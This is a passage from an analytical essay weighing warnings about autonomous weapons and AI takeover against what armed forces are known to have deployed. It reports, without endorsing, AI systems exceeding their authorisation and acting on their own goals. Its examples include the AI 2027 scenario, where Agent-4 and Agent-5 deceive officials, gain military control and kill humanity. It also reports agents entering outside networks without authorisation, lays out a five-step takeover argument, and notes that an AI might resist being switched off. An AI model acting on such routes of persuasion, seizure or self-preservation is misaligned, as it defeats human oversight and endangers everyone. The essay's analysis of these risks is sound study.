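The experiments on human review count against the stronger claim that approval must become a formality. When West Point cadets could examine the evidence themselves, they rejected most of the wrong advice they received.

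### Petraeus's forecast for 2030

Petraeus expects human approval to become rarer and wants armed forces to prepare for this. He made his forecast on the podcast Forecast2050, published on 8 October 2026 according to Mondo's *Jezivo upozorenje bivšeg šefa CIA*. Capital's *Fost șef CIA* quotes him, in Romanian translation, as predicting AI staff officers and the beginning of "autonomous systems of autonomous systems" in only four years. He also uses the quoted phrase elsewhere in English. According to Webtekno, sensors would send data to a central command network, which would direct weapons to their targets with little or no human supervision.

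This would delegate command, not just make a drone more independent. But the example he gave at a summit held by the Indian broadcaster NDTV was fairly narrow. In it, an AI agent monitors the airspace, detects an incoming drone, chooses an available interceptor and perhaps launches it. Patriot's automatic mode has made similar decisions for decades. Having an agent choose among many separate weapons would be a real advance, but having it send a battalion to attack a town would be a much larger step, because the agent would be choosing the battle's objective.

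In *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn't ready for it*, Petraeus and Flanagan expect platoon-sized and even battalion-sized groups of machines to coordinate without human intervention, and write that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". According to Kurir's *Bivši šef CIA otkrio šta nas čeka 2030*, they also say in the article that life-and-death decisions should remain essentially human, especially in democracies.

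These positions are hard to reconcile if a human decision means approving each attack, but easier if people can make the decision in advance. In October, Petraeus advocated machines that act on "very, very specific criteria and direction programmed by a human". On that view, an officer who tells a swarm to destroy artillery in a certain valley has made the human decision, even though software selects each gun to attack.

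Petraeus told the same summit that "we're not yet at truly autonomous warfare" and that systems without a human pilot or driver were still at a very early stage. He thought more of them might appear by the end of 2026 or during 2027. The public record supports his description of the present. His forecast for 2030 will be harder to check, because "minimal" supervision could describe almost any arrangement. A clear test would be whether an order has been issued that allows software to assign units and weapons without anyone's approval. A demonstration of an AI "staff officer" that writes plans for a colonel would not meet that test.

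### Superintelligence and the military

The most detailed story of a superintelligence that gains military power is AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over the research that produces their successors. One of the systems, Agent-4, develops goals of its own and designs the next, Agent-5, to serve them. The story then divides into two endings. In the one where OpenBrain keeps racing against a Chinese rival, the military part proceeds roughly as follows:

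1. In late 2027, Agent-5 offers to help the armed forces with weapons research and cyberattacks. Military leaders and cabinet members begin to consult it daily.
2. In 2028 it convinces the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, and promises better ones within months. Commanders "puts aside their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop", in the authors' slightly ungrammatical phrase about the "top brass". Chinese AI systems make the same case in Beijing.
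3. Both countries build robot factories under AI management and fill their arsenals.
4. In 2029 the two AI systems arrange a peace treaty that replaces them both with a single successor, which secretly serves their goals.
5. In 2030 the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill most of the survivors.

The authors call this one branch among many that they explored, and compare guessing a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. In the other ending, the company slows down and people keep control. In July 2025, the authors added a year and a half to their median forecast for when an AI will outperform the best human programmers, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. The military passages begin in late 2027, so no one can yet say whether they will come true.

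Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a more sweeping claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding similar to today's, everyone on Earth will die. They give no date, and their claim doesn't depend on any government handing over its weapons. In their illustrative story, the AI gets money and human helpers over the internet and eventually releases an engineered virus.

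The *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more cautious. Its February 2026 edition treats loss of control as a possible future risk on which experts disagree. It concludes that current systems lack the abilities that loss of control would require, but are improving in relevant areas, such as working longer without supervision. It also reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes it harder for laboratories to predict how a model will behave in use.

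Put in general terms, the argument that a superintelligence could take control of armed forces has five steps:

1. Someone builds an AI that is far better than people at strategy, hacking and persuasion.
2. Its goals differ from those its makers intended, and they fail to notice or correct this.
3. Military power, or at least the power to prevent armed forces from stopping it, would help it reach those goals.
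4. It finds a way to get that power.
5. People can't take the power back.

Any of these steps could be wrong. AI 2027 defends the second by describing how training works. Trainers reward answers that look good to them. Outside areas such as mathematics, where they can check the answer, a model may earn the same reward for seeming honest as for being honest. This is plausible, but AI 2027 admits that experts disagree about what goals such systems would have. The third step doesn't require an AI that wants to rule, because an AI with almost any long-term goal might try to prevent people from switching it off.

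### Grant, dependence and seizure

The evidence about deployment matters most for the fourth step, getting military power. An AI could be given control by a government, gain it as commanders come to depend on its advice, or take it through hacking or persuasion.

A grant is the easiest to look for, because a president or general would have to authorise software to direct forces, and the units would need orders and training to obey it. No such grant is publicly known, and a broad one would be hard to hide for long. This is reasonable evidence that armed forces have not put an AI in command so far. It is weaker evidence about 2028 in the scenario, when commanders face a frightening rival and have an AI adviser that has been right for months.

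If armed forces gave up control by coming to depend on AI, there would be no such order to find. In AI 2027, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions in mid-2028, but the authorities almost always give it. AI 2027 suggests that officials would find losing access to Agent-5 as disabling as working without a laptop and being abandoned by their best friend. A general with no staff left who could write another plan has lost much of the practical power to refuse the AI's plan, even if he still has the right to.

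Armed forces already depend on software to some extent, as the officers who expected Maven to flag old intelligence apparently did. Their reliance shows how a weakness could arise, but it isn't evidence that an AI is exploiting one, because Maven is not known to pursue goals of its own. An armed force could measure the weakness by switching the software off during an exercise and counting how many plans its staff can still produce.

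An AI system could also take control of weapons without being given it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had entered outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation. These incidents are evidence that agents can break into some networks and go beyond what people intended, but they do not show that an agent has entered a classified military network, taken control of a weapon or tried to gain lasting power. Many military networks have no direct connection to the internet, and launching a weapon can require physical steps by a crew.

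They also don't show that military networks are safe. In October 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that between 2012 and 2017 testers found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the major weapon systems under development that they tested. In one case, two testers took an hour to get into a system and a day to gain full control of it. The testers had the Pentagon's permission, and the Pentagon may have fixed those faults since, but the results show that we can't assume weapons are secure just because they are military.

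An AI might find it easier to persuade people than to break codes. AI 2027 deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. In its scenario, the AI Agent-5 is extremely good at ordinary lobbying: it trades favours, produces evidence for a story that officials already want to believe, and plays down arguments against its own interests. Persuasion can therefore lead to the other two outcomes, since a persuaded president might grant an AI control of weapons.

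The absence of a grant is limited reassurance because an AI might also gain control through dependence or seizure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hostile superintelligence existed and had a 10 per cent chance of gaining control by grant, 20 per cent through dependence and 20 per cent by seizure, independently of one another. Its chance of succeeding in at least one way would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8), or about 42 per cent. If it were certain that governments would never make a grant, the chance would fall only to 36 per cent. The figure would be much lower if dependence and seizure were nearly impossible, but that would need a separate argument.

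### The sceptics' case

AI 2027 appeared in the same month as its best-known rival, written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Berkman Klein Center's *AI Normal Technology* (2025) sums up their view that AI is comparable to electricity. They reject treating it as "akin to a separate species", but they don't mean that its effects will be small.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, because AI methods, the applications built on them and the adoption of those applications proceed at different speeds. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and a growing part of human work to consist of controlling AI.

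Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with programming. Language models are the method, a code editor with AI is the product, and individuals making simple apps are the early adopters. The last stage is adaptation, when people reorganise what they do around the technology. He stresses that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. For a drone, the method would be software that recognises trucks, and the product would be a drone with a search mode. Early adoption would be a few units using that mode in a few attacks. Adaptation would mean that an army had rebuilt its training, supply and command around it. Judging by the public evidence, self-targeting attack drones are somewhere in early adoption.

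In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds because it works within stable institutions, while the complexity and uncertainty of war tend to frustrate ambitious automation. A company that recommends films can learn from millions of similar choices by viewers who aren't trying to fool it, whereas an enemy hides, jams signals and changes tactics as soon as a method works against it. Lindsay also notes that hopes and fears about autonomous weapons have been common for over 50 years, and that excitement about AI has often ended in disappointment.

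Lindsay expects armed forces to make their procedures more bureaucratic so that AI can work, and to use it mostly in more orderly settings. This could still lead to unmanageable administration and overlooked suffering in long, limited conflicts. The reported use of target lists in Gaza is closer to this bureaucratic use of AI than to a robot army.

Sceptics can also point out that weapons need supplies, and people to load missiles, refuel aircraft and replace broken parts. An aircraft carrier has a crew of several thousand, who would probably notice if their orders stopped making sense. An AI that broke into the carrier's network might cause great damage but could not make the ship fight for long against the crew's will.

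A further objection is that distant scenarios distract from present harm. Another open letter from the Future of Life Institute had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. In March 2023 the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, with two colleagues, argued that it dwelt on hypothetical dangers and neglected the harm companies were already causing with AI. Applied to war, the objection would be that a minister can promise never to let a superintelligence command the army while approving reviews of 20 seconds per target.

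### Replies to the sceptics

Lawfare responds that slow adoption may not apply to war. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat military AI as an exception with "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis". Most industries are slow to adopt AI because of legal risk, cost or habit, but armed forces in many countries are hurrying to adopt it. Lawfare's examples include Israel's use of AI against Hamas, the spread of AI-enabled weapons in Sudan and elsewhere in Africa, and a race involving the United States, China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

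The exception is important but doesn't refute the sceptics. Ukraine adopted terminal guidance very quickly, but the Pentagon missed its target for Replicator. Lawfare's examples also concern the spread of AI, and an army can buy a lot of AI without letting any of it decide on an attack.

*AI is not normal technology* instead criticises Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, which it says moves from the claim that effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI continues the pattern of earlier technologies, and then to the claim that it is only a tool. The criticism is logically fair, because something can spread slowly and still be unlike anything before it. However, the essay concludes that the United States and its allies must not slow their defences while their adversaries speed up, so it is not a call for restraint.

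Slow adoption could even help an AI gain control by making people dependent on it. An army that hands over one planning task a year may never have to decide whether to give up command. But each year also gives auditors and officers another chance to notice mistakes. Which effect is stronger depends on whether anyone keeps the skills and records needed to find those mistakes.

AI 2027 also addresses the need for people and supplies. In its scenario, crews and factory workers cooperate because the orders appear legitimate and the pay is excellent. Robots later replace them, with a million new robots built each month by the end of 2028. AI 2027 bases this rate on the observation that a car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a robot economy might double in about a year.

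At that rate, a robot economy one-thousandth the size of the human one would need ten years to catch up. Their timetable of about two years depends on much faster doubling or on governments converting existing factories, as they did in the Second World War. Both would need extensive government help, so this is one of the scenario's weaker parts. Supply is also less of an obstacle to an AI whose goal is to kill people than to one whose goal is to command an army. The scenarios in AI 2027 and by Yudkowsky and Soares both end with a pathogen, which doesn't require a fleet.

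Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the distraction claim in 2025 in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about catastrophic risks from AI became more concerned about those risks, but no less concerned about present harm. This is good evidence about the public, but it doesn't show how a ministry divides its staff or how a diplomatic conference divides its time.

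### Five explanations for the gap

Several explanations could account for the difference between the warnings and what armed forces are known to have done.

A prediction may not have come true because the warning came early or because people acted on it. The 2015 signatories wanted to prevent an arms race, and a ban would have made their predictions false. SIPRI found that controversy over autonomous targeting had helped to stop some Western weapons similar to Harpy, but that was before the letter. This explanation becomes an excuse if no outcome could show a warning to be wrong. The letter's predictions can be tested because they came with a timeframe of "years, not decades", while Yudkowsky and Soares give no date.

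Many warnings also apply only under certain conditions. This explains most of the gap between warnings and deployment for superintelligence, which nobody has publicly shown, and for escalation at machine speed, which requires automated forces on both sides. Citing peaceful years as proof that Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong, or a drone strike as proof that they are right, misreads their warning about superintelligence. Unmet conditions don't explain the gap for the warning about human approval, because its conditions already exist.

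Slow adoption best explains why self-targeting drones are still rare. Matviyuk estimates that automatic targeting finds less than half of targets, which would be reason enough for many commanders to keep a pilot. RUSI's *The Future of War*, a podcast from a British defence think tank with Petraeus as its guest, also cites institutional and political resistance to replacing older equipment. If this explanation is right, the use of self-targeting drones is only delayed and should rise as target recognition improves, and better cameras could change practice more than a new policy would.

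Secrecy could make the gap look larger than it is, but how much it can hide depends on how many people have to know. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing it in a given year. A test known to 20 people would then have a 98 per cent chance of staying secret for a year, but a new system of command known to 5,000 would have less than a 1 per cent chance. Real secrets can last longer than this because armed forces choose the people who keep them and punish those who don't. The F-117 stealth aircraft flew for seven years before the US Air Force admitted that it existed. Secrecy is therefore a good explanation for missing reports of small tests and software modes, but it doesn't explain well why there is no sign of an AI commanding an army. A limited trial of such a system could still have stayed secret.

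Finally, some speakers gain from alarming or reassuring people. The Forum with Becky Quick's *Inside the Future of Warfare with General David H. Petraeus* introduces him as a partner at KKR, a large investment firm. NDTV Profit's *Nobel Laureate-Level AI Model By December* (2026) reports that at the Delhi summit he urged every country to move faster because "we don't have five years". Human Rights Watch complains that technology suppliers repeat and amplify such talk of urgency. Campaigners also need attention, and authors who predict extinction have books to sell. Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign in Iran, has an interest in assuring people that humans always make the final decision.

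These interests are a reason to check what people say, but they don't explain the gap well, because they can lead people to overstate or understate autonomy. A drone maker may exaggerate it to a customer and deny it to a regulator. Statements that go against the speaker's interest are more useful. Matviyuk sells semi-autonomous drones, yet he said that automatic targeting misses most targets. Petraeus wants armies to adopt autonomy quickly, yet he said that truly autonomous warfare had not arrived.

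### Where deployment ran ahead of the public debate

Sometimes deployment has come before the warning. Israel's Harpy was choosing which radar to attack about 25 years before the open letter said that deploying autonomous weapons would soon be feasible. The letter was aimed at newer machines that could hunt people, but its definition also covered Harpy.

The reported Ukrainian test is more worrying. It took place around mid-2024 but became public only in June 2026. If Kokhanovskyy's account is correct, the test was already about nine months old in March 2025, when Kateryna Bondar's contacts at the front still thought "real killer robots" were far off. They may not have heard of it. Diplomats in Geneva also spent those two years discussing rules for autonomous weapons without knowing about a possible case in a war that dozens of governments were following closely.

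If small tests take two years to become public, reports from 2026 mostly describe what armies were doing in 2024, apart from cases like Zaporizhzhia, where wreckage fell in a city. Any tests that began after Russia and Ukraine improved their software might not be reported until 2028.
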